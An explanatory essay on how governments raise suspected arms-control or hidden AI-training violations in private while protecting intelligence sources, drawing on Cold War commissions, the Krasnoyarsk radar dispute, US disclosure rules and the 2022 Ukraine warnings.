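# Raising suspicions of secret weapons or AI work in private without revealing sources

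## Why suspicions are raised in private

Governments that suspect each other of breaking an arms control agreement often raise the matter privately before saying anything in public. The United States and the Soviet Union created a standing body for these conversations in 1972, as part of their first agreements on nuclear missiles, and the negotiators of later treaties on nuclear, chemical and conventional weapons adapted the idea. AI has begun to pose a similar problem, because a government or an AI company may suspect that a rival is hiding a large-scale training run, meaning AI model training that uses enough computing power to come under a proposed limit or reporting duty.

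Typically, one party, the accuser, believes that another, the accused, is breaking a rule. (These terms don't imply that the suspicion is true.) The accuser's best evidence might be an intercepted telephone call or a report from an official inside the accused's programme. If the accuser reveals that evidence, the accused can work out where it came from, then move its calls to another line or imprison the official. If the accuser reveals nothing, it is asking people to take its word when they know it has an interest in the matter. So it has to decide what to say, whom to tell and how much to hold back.

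Intelligence agencies call the people, sensors and techniques at risk here their sources and methods. The political scientists Carnegie and Carson named the accuser's choice in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019). Their fuller account, *Secrets in Global Governance*, sets two conditions, both of which must hold for the dilemma to arise. The accuser must stand to gain something by exposing the violation (the incrimination benefit), and it must stand to lose something when others change their behaviour in response (the adaptation cost). If the accused already knows about the satellite overhead, or lacks the means to move its programme underground, the accuser loses little by showing the photographs and can publish them.

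States do adapt when they learn how they are being watched. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began to encrypt its telemetry, the performance data that a missile transmits during a test flight. According to *Technology and politics*, a 1985 study from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, it did so after its spies learned how much American satellites could pick up. Even a successful disclosure can harm later intelligence collection. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy had his UN ambassador confront the Soviets with photographs from U-2 spy planes. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the world learned only later about a human source, the Soviet military intelligence officer Oleg Penkovsky. The United States had chosen carefully what to reveal, and the photographs achieved their diplomatic purpose. Yet Carnegie and Carson quote internal memos from 1963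 in which the CIA concluded that the disclosures had impaired American collection and taught the Soviets which mistakes to avoid.

### Detecting, judging and proving

People arguing about cheating tend to treat three claims as one: that something happened, that it broke a rule, and that others should accept this.

Much of the technical work of detection relies on national technical means, the treaty term for a state's own satellites, seismic stations and other remote sensors. The US-Soviet treaties of the 1970s rely on this term but never define it. SIPRI says this was partly because American officials did not want to list their more sensitive systems, so protecting sources shaped even the wording of the treaties.

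Judging compliance means comparing sensor data with the wording of a rule. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, say such assessments are almost always a matter of judgement, and sometimes of politics. SIPRI's list of what governments call violations helps to explain why. A state may cheat deliberately for military gain. It may do something that the text allows but that undermines the agreement, or something lawful that makes compliance harder to check. Its own people may disobey orders, as when CIA researchers kept samples of biological toxins that President Nixon had ordered them to destroy, which came out only in 1975. The two sides may read an ambiguous clause differently. The accuser may also have misread its data, in which case there is no violation.

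SIPRI knew of no discovered case of deliberate cheating for military gain between the two superpowers, and thought large-scale cheating nearly impossible to hide. Evidence of illicit Soviet biological weapons work later undermined that confidence, and Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, describes some Soviet violations as egregious. SIPRI's observation that most disputes arise in a grey area around clearly forbidden activity holds up better. In that area, an honest accuser can easily be wrong about what it has seen.

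Proving a violation is harder still, because it means persuading people who lack the accuser's data and may not want to act. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) describes a case in which a station recorded faint tremors in 2020. A US official judged them to be a nuclear explosion at China's test site, but the organisation that runs the station said the data alone were not enough to establish the cause. The strategist Fred Iklé argued in 1961 that high odds of detection will not deter a violator that expects to discourage, avoid or withstand the reaction. Revisiting his argument forty years later, Roberts adds that other governments may find it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to agree to punish anyone.

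A government needs to establish much less to raise a suspicion in private than to make a public accusation. UNIDIR and VERTIC's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook on how states check arms agreements, distinguishes a suspicion of non-compliance from an allegation and from a finding. In private, a government can raise a suspicion without making an allegation, for example by asking what a building is for before it has decided whether the building breaks the treaty.

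### What privacy gains

The usual argument for privacy is that it protects the source, but this needs some care. The accused is the party best placed to find and shut down the source, and in a private conversation the accused is the one listening. Confidentiality hides nothing from it. What privacy does is reduce the amount of evidence that the accuser has to show. A public charge has to convince governments and voters who know nothing of the matter. A private one has to move a single listener who, if guilty, already knows the facts and needs only to learn that somebody else knows them too. A date or the name of a town may be enough. (If the accused is innocent, a date and the name of a town may leave it baffled, which is one reason the demand for specific evidence is so contentious.)

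Privacy also lets an accused government correct a violation without admitting it publicly. SIPRI makes this point about violations that subordinates commit without permission. Governments dislike admitting to incompetence or insubordination, and when foreigners accuse them in public, their leaders tend to protect the culprits instead of quietly correcting them. SIPRI gives no example, but its point fits the practice of the US-Soviet treaty bodies. UNIDIR and VERTIC report that these bodies met away from the press and public so that both sides would speak frankly.

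Raising a suspicion in private also limits the damage to the accuser if it turns out to be wrong. Intelligence agencies produce many false alarms because, as SIPRI describes it, junior analysts are severely penalised for missing a signal and so pass many doubtful ones upwards. Asking about a false alarm in private leads to a meeting and some embarrassment, but the damage can be far greater in public. The Reagan administration charged that the Soviet Union and its allies were using toxic weapons, known as "yellow rain", in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan, and it failed to persuade its own friends. Roberts reports that many of them concluded that the United States could not keep its evidence straight, and he was still tracing distrust of American claims to that episode in 2001. Nobody can say how a private inquiry would have gone, but it would have put much less of Washington's credibility at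 stake.

The last advantage of raising suspicions in private is that talks on other subjects can continue. Public accusation makes negotiation harder but doesn't rule it out. In Podvig and Woolf's account of a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, Washington publicly called the radar a treaty violation in 1984 and kept up the charge, yet the two governments signed a major missile treaty in 1987. SIPRI therefore goes too far in endorsing the view that a government cannot logically negotiate with a state it has just accused of cheating on the same issue. It mocks the Reagan administration for sending the Senate a list of Soviet violations in the same week in 1984 that the president called for new talks. Governments also combine public accusation with private talks. The Trump administration has done this over China's suspected nuclear tests, and was holding quiet talks about them by September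 2026, according to the newspaper report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026).

### What privacy costs

When a suspicion is raised in secret, no third party can see the evidence and object, so an accuser can exaggerate or bring a weak charge to gain leverage in an unrelated bargain. The accused has good reason to suspect this, particularly if the accuser has removed the details needed to test the claim. A body with only two members cannot settle the matter either. UNIDIR and VERTIC note that it can deadlock when relations are poor, which leaves each side with its own opinion and the right to withdraw from the treaty.

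The accused can also stall more easily in private, because nobody else sees that it hasn't answered, and if it is guilty it can use the time to remove evidence. The United States first raised the Krasnoyarsk radar in a confidential treaty body in 1983. The Soviet Union maintained that the radar was for tracking objects in space, and agreed to dismantle it only in September 1989. Privacy doesn't fully explain the six-year delay, because the charge was public for five of those years. According to Podvig and Woolf, the Soviet leadership gave way when it wanted further arms agreements badly enough, and neither secrecy nor publicity would have done much without that motive.

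The third drawback is that when a government handles suspected cheating in private, its opponents at home can say it is hiding the cheating to save the treaty. American critics of the missile agreements of the 1970s said this. They argued that Moscow kept its violations just ambiguous enough for Washington to explain them away, and that Washington willingly did so. SIPRI treats the charge with contempt, but a government that keeps its evidence secret has trouble rebutting it. The Carter administration eventually breached the confidentiality of the US-Soviet commission to win support for a new treaty.

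Keeping suspicions private may also weaken deterrence. The prospect of public disgrace is supposed to help restrain would-be violators, but a threat of exposure that is never carried out will eventually stop working. SIPRI dislikes public charges but accepts that this argument has force when the violation is serious and premeditated. Deciding which violations are serious is difficult. SIPRI doubts that any stable political test exists, since leaders can exaggerate or play down the same ambiguous evidence as it suits them. It would rather ask whether the violation makes a military difference, but even that test requires the two sides to agree roughly on the military balance.

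### From suspicion to resolution

A suspicion that runs its full course passes through five decisions, though the parties may settle the matter at any of them.

The accuser may start by sanitising its intelligence, which means rewriting or cutting it so that it conveys a conclusion without showing how officials obtained it. Carnegie and Carson argue that this often removes the details that others need to check the claim, and that without them the conclusion looks like an unsupported assertion from an interested party.

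The accuser then chooses a channel. It can write to the other side's leader or go through its embassy. It can also use a consultative commission, if a treaty provides for one, where treaty parties meet in confidence to discuss doubts about compliance. Or it can take its information to an inspectorate, an international body with its own staff and rights of access, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Acton (2014) explains in *International Verification and Intelligence* that national intelligence agencies are better at finding the first clue to a hidden activity, while inspectorates have the legitimacy to go and look.

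Under some treaties, the accuser can then make a clarification request, a formal question that the accused must answer within a set time. Elsewhere, the accused can explain itself, correct the problem, deny everything, or refuse to engage until it sees specific evidence.

An accuser that is not satisfied with the reply may ask for an on-site inspection. The strongest form is the challenge inspection, which a party can request at short notice for a suspect site. Managed access rules let the inspected state shield unrelated secrets, such as a commercial process in the next room, while the inspectors settle the question they came for. UNIDIR and VERTIC describe challenge inspections as rare and a last resort, because the request implies an accusation and a refusal can look like an admission of guilt.

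The last option is to go public, before the UN Security Council, in a published report or through the press. Governments do not always follow this order. In a dispute over a Russian cruise missile, the United States raised its concern privately in 2013 and announced it in 2014, but the treaty's commission for such questions did not hold a formal meeting on the missile until late 2016.

### Where AI differs

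All of this depends on treaties. Arms control agreements define violations, sometimes down to the range of a missile in kilometres, and many of them name a body to hear complaints. No international agreement limits AI training, so a suspicion about AI may instead concern a domestic rule, such as a duty to report large training runs to a regulator, a company's voluntary promise, or a capability that the accuser fears but nobody has forbidden. In the last case, the accuser may detect the activity and still have no violation to judge or prove, and the accused has no obligation to answer questions or accept a visit. The first government channels for AI, including the US-China incident channel, date from 2026. An incident channel is for warning each other of serious events involving AI systems, a narrower purpose than questioning what a rival is doing in its data centres.

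## Wording a suspicion so that it does not expose the source

A diplomat who raises a suspicion with a foreign government usually works from talking points, and the agency that collected the intelligence has a large say in what goes into them. The United States' procedure is the easiest to describe because the government has published much of it.

### From secret report to talking points

Suppose an American agency intercepts a call in which an engineer mentions work at a hidden weapons site. If the report would help the other side work out how the agency got it, the agency can mark it "originator controlled". Under *Application of Dissemination Controls*, guidance that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued to the US intelligence agencies in 2012, nobody may then pass the report beyond the organisations that first received it, or take legal or operational action on it,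 without the agency's permission. Officials who want to use it more widely have to explain why and list everyone who will see it. The agency normally has three days to review the request, or 24 hours in urgent cases, which include "diplomatic intercession". If it refuses, it has to give its reasons in writing, and the officials can appeal to the Director. A declassified CIA memo contains a complaint that some readers put controlled reports into briefings without clearing them first.

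The diplomats can ask for a tearline, a passage that gives the substance of the report without the details that point to its source. Under ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination* (2012), the agency may cut anything that identifies the source, operational details, and material that a foreign partner supplied on restrictive terms, but the facts and judgements that remain must be consistent with the original. Diplomats can propose their own wording, but the agency has to approve it. If the agency later revises its view of the source's credibility, it must tell whoever received the tearline, which could be awkward if an ambassador has already read it out to a minister.

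Officials need a further decision before they take classified material to a foreign government. ODNI's *Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence* (2013) distinguishes disclosure, which means showing or telling something without leaving a copy, from release, which means handing over a copy. Disclosure is attractive to an accuser because the accused can't take the document away and study it. In either case, officials must normally expect the recipient to protect what it learns, but an accused government will pass it straight to its own counter-intelligence service. The directive still allows disclosure or release in exceptional cases, if the expected benefit outweighs the damage from a likely compromise.

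The companion rules, ODNI's *Criteria for Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence*, are stricter. If a country neither helped produce the intelligence nor consented to its collection, officials generally may give it classified intelligence about itself only when there is a "clear and overriding benefit" to the United States and the Director approves. A private accusation that draws on classified material is therefore an exception under American rules. The criteria also generally bar officials from identifying a source by name, title, position or description, or revealing a sensitive collection activity, even by inference. Disclosure by inference is the hardest to prevent, because what the other side can infer depends on what it already knows.

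If the listener is an ambassador or a minister, ODNI's *Procedures for Interagency Coordination Prior to Foreign Disclosure and Release* (2014) adds another round of clearance. The request must state who will hear the material, where, when and why, and what sourcing supports it. The agencies that must see the request include the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the State Department's intelligence bureau, and they have up to seven business days to respond. If analysts disagreed, the foreign official must also be given the dissenting view, unless all the agencies involved agree to omit it. An accused government that can't examine the evidence would then at least learn that some of the accuser's analysts had doubts.

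All this takes time, and Byman (2025), in an essay on how the United States shares intelligence with its allies, criticises the release system for putting security above sharing. By contrast, ODNI's *Intelligence Diplomacy*, a directive of January 2025, instructs agencies to produce more material that can support diplomacy and to use public and commercial information to do so. The directive remains on the official list, ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, which notes that the policies are under review.

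Congress has also protected sources in its own reporting requirements. Section 2577 of the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* requires the Secretary of State to report to Congress on how far arms control agreements can be verified, assuming that the other side could use every method of concealment the agreement does not expressly prohibit. But unless another law provides otherwise, the section does not require the Secretary to disclose sensitive information about intelligence sources or methods, or about the people who do the verification work. It doesn't forbid such disclosure either, and it doesn't govern what a diplomat may tell the accused.

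A neighbouring provision of the U.S. Code requires an annual report that identifies every open question about other countries' compliance and is unclassified as far as practicable. Detailed intelligence can go into classified annexes. An accused government may therefore be able to read that there is a question about it, but not the reasons for the question, which stay in an annex that only Congress sees.

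### How each detail narrows the search

An invented example shows why agencies argue over single words. A government runs a secret weapons site that some 4,000 people know about, including guards, drivers and builders. Sixty of them know that one of its buildings is for testing warhead parts, and 6 of those 60 know that a trial took place there on 14 March. One of the six tells a foreign intelligence service everything.

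| What the accuser mentions | People who could have leaked it | What an innocent government could do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The site | 4,000 | Describe the site in general terms |
| The site and the building's supposed purpose | 60 | Explain the building, or show it to a visitor |
| The site, the purpose and the date | 6 | Produce the records for that day |

If investigators can question two people a day, they will need about five and a half years for the first list, a month for the second, and three days for the third.

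Now suppose that the source misunderstood what he saw, and the building tests parts for civilian rockets. The government has nothing to hide, but if it hears only that it is doing something illicit at the site, it has to guess which of perhaps dozens of buildings caused the alarm. Given the building and the date, it could open the log for 14 March and clear the matter up in an afternoon. The detail most dangerous to the source is also the one that would correct the accuser's mistake fastest. (The source is in danger in this version too. He still passed secrets to a foreign service, even though he got them wrong.)

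The search would be less precise than the numbers make it look. The accused may not know exactly who knew what, because people gossip. It also can't be sure that a person was the source, since somebody might have tapped a telephone.

Separate details can also combine to expose the source. Suppose the accuser mentions the building's purpose in spring and the supplier of its pumps in autumn. Sixty people know the purpose and 200 know the supplier, but only three know both. Each remark alone would be less dangerous than the date, but the two together are more dangerous. An accuser therefore has to keep track of everything its officials have said on the subject, in every department and over several years. The American rules of 2014 provide for a central registry of what agencies have told senior foreign officials, which should help.

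### Ways of saying less

An accuser can state its conclusion and leave out the data: "We believe that you are testing warhead parts at an undeclared site." A guilty government learns that somebody has found it out, but not how. An innocent one can only deny the claim, and an ally has nothing to check. Even the conclusion alone can help expose the source. In the example, only 60 people know what the building is for, so the accusation cuts the list of possible sources from 4,000 to 60.

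An open question gives away much less. Anyone with a satellite photograph could ask what the large building in the north-east corner is for. Asking also doesn't commit the accuser to a claim, which is useful if it isn't sure. But a vague question is easy to answer vaguely. If the government replies that the building is a warehouse, the accuser has to accept this or reveal that it knows better. The Soviet explanation of the Krasnoyarsk radar was an answer of this kind. Even so, if the accuser is confident of its source, it can learn from a false answer that the other side is hiding the work, without revealing any evidence.

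Naming the site but not the date protects the six people who knew about the trial, but it also lets the accused government choose when to open the building and clean it up first. The accuser might ask for six months of records so that 14 March does not stand out. This would require an innocent government to produce far more paperwork, even though a guilty one would need to falsify only a single page.

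Often the best choice is to find other evidence for the same point. Commercial satellite pictures may show the building, customs records may show who bought the pumps, and the site's engineers may have published papers on a related problem. The accuser can give all of this to the accused, an ally or the IAEA, and the recipient can check it independently. Nilsson (2025), in *Intelligence and Strategic Communication*, a study for a NATO-affiliated research centre in Riga, argues that the growth of open-source investigation has made governments more willing to disclose intelligence, because public evidence can support their claims without endangering their sources.

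In the classic case, Kennedy used U-2 photographs in 1962 while keeping Oleg Penkovsky's role as a source secret. Harrington (2022), in *Intelligence Disclosures in the Ukraine Crisis and Beyond*, notes that the Soviets already knew about the aircraft and what it could do, which probably made the photographs easier to release. Any hint of Penkovsky's role could have led to his execution. The Soviet Union did execute him in 1963, but the photographs did not give him away, because it had arrested him three days before the UN session. The harm to later collection fell on the known aircraft rather than on a secret source.

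Substitution worked in Cuba because missile sites are large and recognizable. It works less well when the suspicion concerns what something is for. Harrington observes that public sources now reveal a great deal about what a state can do but much less about what it intends. A satellite can photograph the building in the example every clear day without showing that anyone tests warheads in it. If the substitute is weaker than the secret evidence, listeners will judge the charge by the substitute. The accused may also wonder why the accuser chose to photograph that building.

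An accuser can also wait until more people know the secret, or until a second source could explain how it found out. Something similar may have helped the United States before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Former intelligence officials told The Intercept (2022) that each order President Putin gave meant more officials had to know about the plan and notify others, so it could not stay secret for long. But the secret may not spread very far. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), a US Army War College study of American intelligence sharing over Ukraine, reports that the field commanders who had to carry out the plan still had not received it in February. Waiting also gives the accused time to finish the work or move it. In the example, a year's delay might protect the source very well, but the building might be empty by then.

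### The warnings before the invasion of Ukraine

American officials who warned that Russia would invade Ukraine faced the same choices about wording as officials who suspect a hidden weapons site. They spoke privately to Russia, Ukraine and doubtful allies before they went public, and the reactions differed.

In early November 2021 President Biden sent the CIA director, William Burns, to Moscow. Putin was on the Black Sea coast, so Burns spoke to him on a Kremlin telephone line. Jones writes that Burns told Putin the United States was watching the troops near Ukraine and set out the consequences of an invasion. Burns left believing that Putin had already decided to attack. More evidence would probably have achieved little, since Putin knew his own plans. Jones argues that Putin thought Russia could withstand the consequences.

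The Ukrainians, by contrast, wanted evidence. At about the same time, Secretary of State Antony Blinken privately told President Zelensky of strong indications of a large invasion, but Zelensky found the information too vague. Later that month Ukraine's foreign minister pressed American officials for details and got none. In January Burns went to Kyiv with much more detail, including about a Russian plan to seize Hostomel airport outside the city and fly in troops. Even then, Zelensky and others were frustrated at how little the Americans would reveal about their sources.

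Zelensky had reasons to hold back besides doubting a vague warning. He feared an economic panic, and he worried that mobilising would let Putin call Ukraine the aggressor. He still had both worries after he heard about the airport. Ukraine's military intelligence chief, whose agency had worked with the Americans for years, said publicly in November that his assessment of the timing almost matched theirs. The missing details mattered most to people who could not judge the claim independently.

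NATO's members split in a similar way. When the Director of National Intelligence, Avril Haines, briefed their ambassadors in November, the British, Canadian and Baltic representatives accepted the assessment. French and German officials doubted it, partly because the Russian force looked too small to occupy Ukraine. The allies asked for more proof and received some, but the United States held back raw intelligence for fear of leaks, and the French and Germans remained unconvinced. After a month of briefings, the two camps still disagreed about the analysis but agreed to start planning in case it was right. This was a sensible compromise, because the Americans now only had to get agreement on a precaution that would be worth taking even if they were wrong.

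The public disclosures began on 3 December 2021, when the White House gave *The Washington Post* a declassified document and a map with satellite photographs. The photographs showed forces in place but could not confirm the forecast that as many as 175,000 troops might attack on several fronts early in 2022, so public evidence supported only part of the claim. In the weeks that followed, officials revealed alleged Russian plans for a staged attack, a puppet government and a fake atrocity video.

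Policy officials submitted the material they wanted to share or publish for vetting, and intelligence experts told them what could go out, always without the source or method. General Paul Nakasone, who then ran the National Security Agency, described this at a conference reported by DefenseScoop as a dialogue about what the government had to do and what it had to protect. Jones lists the administration's principles for such releases. For example, a release had to serve a defined policy aim and tell people something they couldn't get from open sources. That second condition limits how far a government can substitute public evidence for secret evidence, because showing only public evidence is safe but may add very little.

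### What vagueness costs

Harrington uses the alleged atrocity video to show how an accuser can lose credibility even when it is right. If the video never appears, the intelligence may have been wrong, or Russia may have dropped the plan because the United States exposed it. Outsiders can't tell which, and an accuser that won't explain its sources will struggle to convince them. Private suspicions carry the same risk. If the government in the invented example cancels its next trial after the accuser raises its suspicion privately, the accuser has succeeded but has nothing to show an ally who asks whether the charge was true.

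Repeated accusations also lose credibility. *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, notes that critics mocked the American warnings as crying wolf because they came so regularly. Listeners can check a precise charge and count it as right or wrong, but after several vague charges that were never settled, they may discount the next one without looking into it. An accused government can also exploit the vagueness by complaining that it has received nothing it could answer, as Russia did in the dispute over its cruise missile.

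Earlier mistakes add to the problem. Nilsson compares the Cuban photographs with Colin Powell's 2003 presentation to the UN Security Council, which used intelligence to argue that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Powell's material had also been declassified, and listeners had little way to test it. The conclusions were wrong, and Nilsson says they damaged American credibility for decades. In 2022, Time reported that some sceptics still cited Iraq as a reason to distrust the new disclosures and feared that officials would release only what suited them.

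Researchers disagree about how much the disclosures achieved. They did not stop the invasion, but Jones thinks it unfair to expect that. He believes they probably disrupted and delayed Russian plans, and credits them with helping to unify NATO. Nilsson is more cautious about deterrence in general, because usually nothing visible happens when it succeeds, and outsiders rarely see how the adversary decided. The journal article *Public intelligence as a strategic tool* calls the use of public intelligence in the war a paradigm shift. Jones doubts that disclosure on this scale will become normal. He argues that every declassified report, however carefully vetted, identifies a person or organisation that the United States is watching, so the adversary learns where to tighten its security. Burns, who had delivered the warning to Putin himself, expected the practice to continue only as an exception,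 because an agency that handles good intelligence recklessly soon stops getting it.

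## Confidential consultation between governments

Burns went to Moscow in 2021 to deliver a single warning. Two governments that expect to doubt each other for years can instead set up a consultative commission. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed during their first missile talks in 1969 that they would need one. The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Standing Consultative Commission* (1972) created it. The commission oversaw the SALT I agreements, mainly the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against missiles, and an interim agreement that froze the number of missile launchers.

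### The Standing Consultative Commission

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) records a secret hearing with the two men who had served as US commissioner, Sidney Graybeal and Robert Buchheim. It describes the procedure in detail, but its favourable picture of the commission needs some caution because the Carter administration declassified it within weeks, while asking the Senate to approve a second treaty, SALT II.

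Each government sent a commissioner, a deputy and whatever advisers it chose. Graybeal had worked on foreign missiles and space activities at the CIA for fourteen years, and his deputies were generals. The first Soviet commissioner was also a general, and his deputy, Viktor Karpov, was a diplomat. There was no neutral chairman, and neither side could outvote the other. The commissioners took turns presiding over the meetings in Geneva, which usually alternated between the Soviet mission and an annexe of the American one. They had to meet at least twice a year, and either could call an extra session.

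On the American side, a question began with an intelligence finding. Officials from several agencies compared it with the treaty and considered how to raise it without exposing the source, and the president decided whether to go ahead. An intelligence officer on the delegation continued to advise on sources during the talks. Buchheim said that every question had to relate to a term of an existing agreement. He thought that simply asking the Soviets what they were doing somewhere "would lead to madness".

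The commissioners were supposed to tell each other in advance, when possible, what they meant to discuss, and they could exchange messages between sessions. On the most sensitive subjects, they met with only their deputies and secretaries present and exchanged formal statements. Graybeal could tell from the replies that his questions were reaching senior levels in Moscow. But the rules, unlike those of the later chemical weapons treaty, set no deadline for an answer.

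Under the commission's regulations, neither side could publish the proceedings without the express consent of both commissioners. The press learned little more than when and where the commissioners met. The minutes of a June 1974 session, since released by the CIA as *US/USSR Standing Consultative Commission* (1974), stayed secret until 2003. But Graybeal pointed out that the Americans had made clear while negotiating the rule that no commissioner could veto a decision by their government to go public. Six congressional committees also received any understandings the commission reached, though not the minutes of the internal meetings that decided what to raise.

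Buchheim believed that privacy let both sides be blunt. He said the word "cheating" came up in the meetings, and that the Soviets would put up with almost any form of address in confidence but did not take it well "out in the street". The drawback, as Senator Edmund Muskie saw it, was that the public heard specific charges against Moscow but only a general assurance that the commission had dealt with them, and people tend to believe the specific charge.

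A State Department summary printed with the hearing describes what the two governments asked each other in the 1970s. These are five of the questions:

| Raised by | What it had seen | The reply | How the matter ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Silos of a new design at Soviet missile bases, 1973 | They were launch-control posts | Further intelligence supported this, and Washington closed the matter in 1977 |
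| United States | An air-defence radar apparently tracking ballistic missiles, 1973–74 | The treaty allowed such radars to monitor test flights | The tracking soon stopped |
| United States | A new missile-defence radar in Kamchatka, 1975 | Kamchatka was already a test range | The two sides agreed which Soviet sites were test ranges |
| United States | Slow dismantling of old launchers, 1976 | 41 launchers were late | Moscow promised to finish by June and to hold back new missile submarines until then |
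| Soviet Union | Large shelters over American missile silos, from 1973 | They kept the weather out | Washington shrank them after 1977 and gave them up in 1979 |

The launchers were the only case in which a government admitted that it had missed an obligation, and the Soviets did so before the Americans had raised the matter. In other cases a government sometimes defended its conduct but changed it anyway, as the Soviets did with the air-defence radar and the Americans with the shelters. This suits an accuser that mainly wants the activity to stop, because it doesn't have to prove anything. But the accuser may never learn what the activity was for. The Soviets may have been using the radar to measure test flights, as they said, and stopped to avoid an argument, or they may have been taking a first step towards a missile defence. The State Department's summary left the question open, and noted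 only that a real upgrade would have required much more testing and visible changes to the rest of the system.

Graybeal cited the radar as proof that the commission could handle a delicate subject without revealing sources. He knew of no case in which the need to protect sources had stopped the United States from raising a question and defending its position. He expected telemetry to be harder. If the Americans complained that encryption was hiding data they needed, the discussion could turn to which data they meant, and then to which signals they could intercept. He was therefore glad that the ban on deliberate concealment was general and did not list the signals. The general wording also made the ban harder to design around. However, Podvig and Woolf trace many of the early disputes to vague treaty language.

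The Soviets also insisted on raising about as many complaints as they received. Their questions covered 177 disused American missile launchers, although the United States had sold some of the sites and one in Idaho held pesticides. Graybeal, who was judging complaints against his own country, thought only the one about the shelters was legitimate. A government that makes accusations through such a commission has to expect questions in return and spend time answering some that it considers frivolous.

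If the two sides reached a common view, they could record it in an agreed text, with equally valid English and Russian versions. An agreed statement settles what a rule means from then on, without having to establish who was right before. The exchange about Kamchatka ended with an agreement of this kind. The Americans achieved little when they tried to limit the size of Soviet missiles with a statement the Soviets had not agreed to. On the last day of the SALT I talks, they declared unilaterally that they would treat any missile significantly larger than the existing light ones as "heavy". The Soviets had refused to accept this definition and later deployed a bigger missile, the SS-19. When Washington complained in the commission in 1975, it could only say that Moscow had ignored an American statement. The SALT II negotiators had to settle the definition. The commission was still producing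 agreed statements in 1997, when it completed one on distinguishing the defences that the ABM Treaty limited from defences against shorter-range missiles, according to the Acronym Institute.

### Later commissions

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 created a Special Verification Commission, the START treaty of 1991 created a Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, and New START, signed in 2010, created a Bilateral Consultative Commission. These treaties also provided for data exchanges and on-site inspections, which gave the commissions more shared facts to work with. Podvig and Woolf report that most questions raised in all these bodies were fairly technical, and that explanations or small changes of procedure could settle them.

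Under START, the commission also resolved a significant problem with telling missile types apart. The treaty prohibited adding warheads to an existing type of missile and required a new type to differ substantially from the old ones. In 2007 Russia tested its single-warhead Topol-M missile with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. Inspectors were supposed to be able to distinguish types by sight, but these two looked the same. The two governments agreed that Russia would mark the launchers and attach a red-painted box to the front of the new missile's container.

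Podvig and Woolf believe that both governments knew the missile could count as a violation, arguably a militarily significant one, since it let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads that it could not otherwise have deployed. Washington apparently decided for political reasons to leave the matter alone. Podvig and Woolf conclude that the outcome of serious disputes depends mainly on whether both sides remain committed to arms control. A commission can find a technical solution if the governments want one, but the INF Treaty also had a commission, and it could not save the treaty when the two countries disagreed over a Russian cruise missile.

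### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards. The treaty prohibited a missile defence of the whole country, and a radar in the interior might support one by tracking missiles overhead and guiding interceptors towards them. By 1983 the United States had detected a very large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia, facing across Soviet territory.

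This suspicion was unusually easy to raise because revealing the source did the United States almost no harm. The rule concerned where the radar stood and which way it pointed, so the Americans didn't need an informant to tell them what it was for. The Soviet Union already knew that American satellites photographed its territory, and it could not hide a building that its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, later compared in size to the Egyptian pyramids.

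When the United States brought up the Krasnoyarsk radar in the Standing Consultative Commission in 1983, the Soviets called it a space-tracking station, which the treaty permitted. They also suggested a definition of the country's periphery that would have included Krasnoyarsk. Washington had a motive besides enforcing the treaty when it published the charge in 1984. President Reagan had recently announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to defend American territory against missiles. The plan was itself incompatible with the treaty, and Podvig and Woolf note that a Soviet violation helped him answer its critics.

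Within a few years, officials on both sides had privately reached much the same view of the radar. In *The Glasnost tours*, the journalist Hoffman (2010) describes a June 1986 CIA report that correctly said the radar was meant to fill a gap in the early-warning network. The Soviets had put it in the wrong place to save money and be near transport. In December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, an official on the Communist Party's Central Committee staff, acknowledged in an internal paper that the radar violated the treaty. In public and in the commission, Soviet officials kept saying it was for tracking objects in space.

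In September 1987 the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov won permission to take three members of the US Congress to the site, along with scientists and journalists. They took more than a thousand photographs, and nobody tried to stop them. The members of Congress found that the radar's location and direction conflicted with the treaty, but they largely agreed that it would be no good for guiding interceptors and doubted that it would be much use for tracking objects in space. The Soviet representatives eventually had to concede the point about tracking in the commission.

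As their explanation failed, the Soviets tried to get something in return for the radar. In October 1987 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, offered to halt construction for a year. George Shultz, the US Secretary of State, replied that the US would accept only dismantling. A month later the five ministers in charge of arms policy, including Shevardnadze, recommended holding out for American concessions. Their paper, *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, cited a new American radar at Thule in Greenland. Podvig and Woolf think this complaint had some merit, but Moscow never managed to trade one radar for the other. Washington insisted on settling the issue separately in this case, as Graybeal had argued in 1979 should be done with each compliance issue.

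The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reports that the Soviet Union next offered to take the radar down if the United States promised to observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years. Karpov, once the deputy commissioner in Geneva and by then the Foreign Ministry's chief arms control expert, announced the offer in July 1988. The United States refused. When a review of the treaty ended in August without agreement, it declared that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until the radar was gone. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*, the United States also threatened to call the radar a "material breach", which would have given it legal grounds to leave the treaty.

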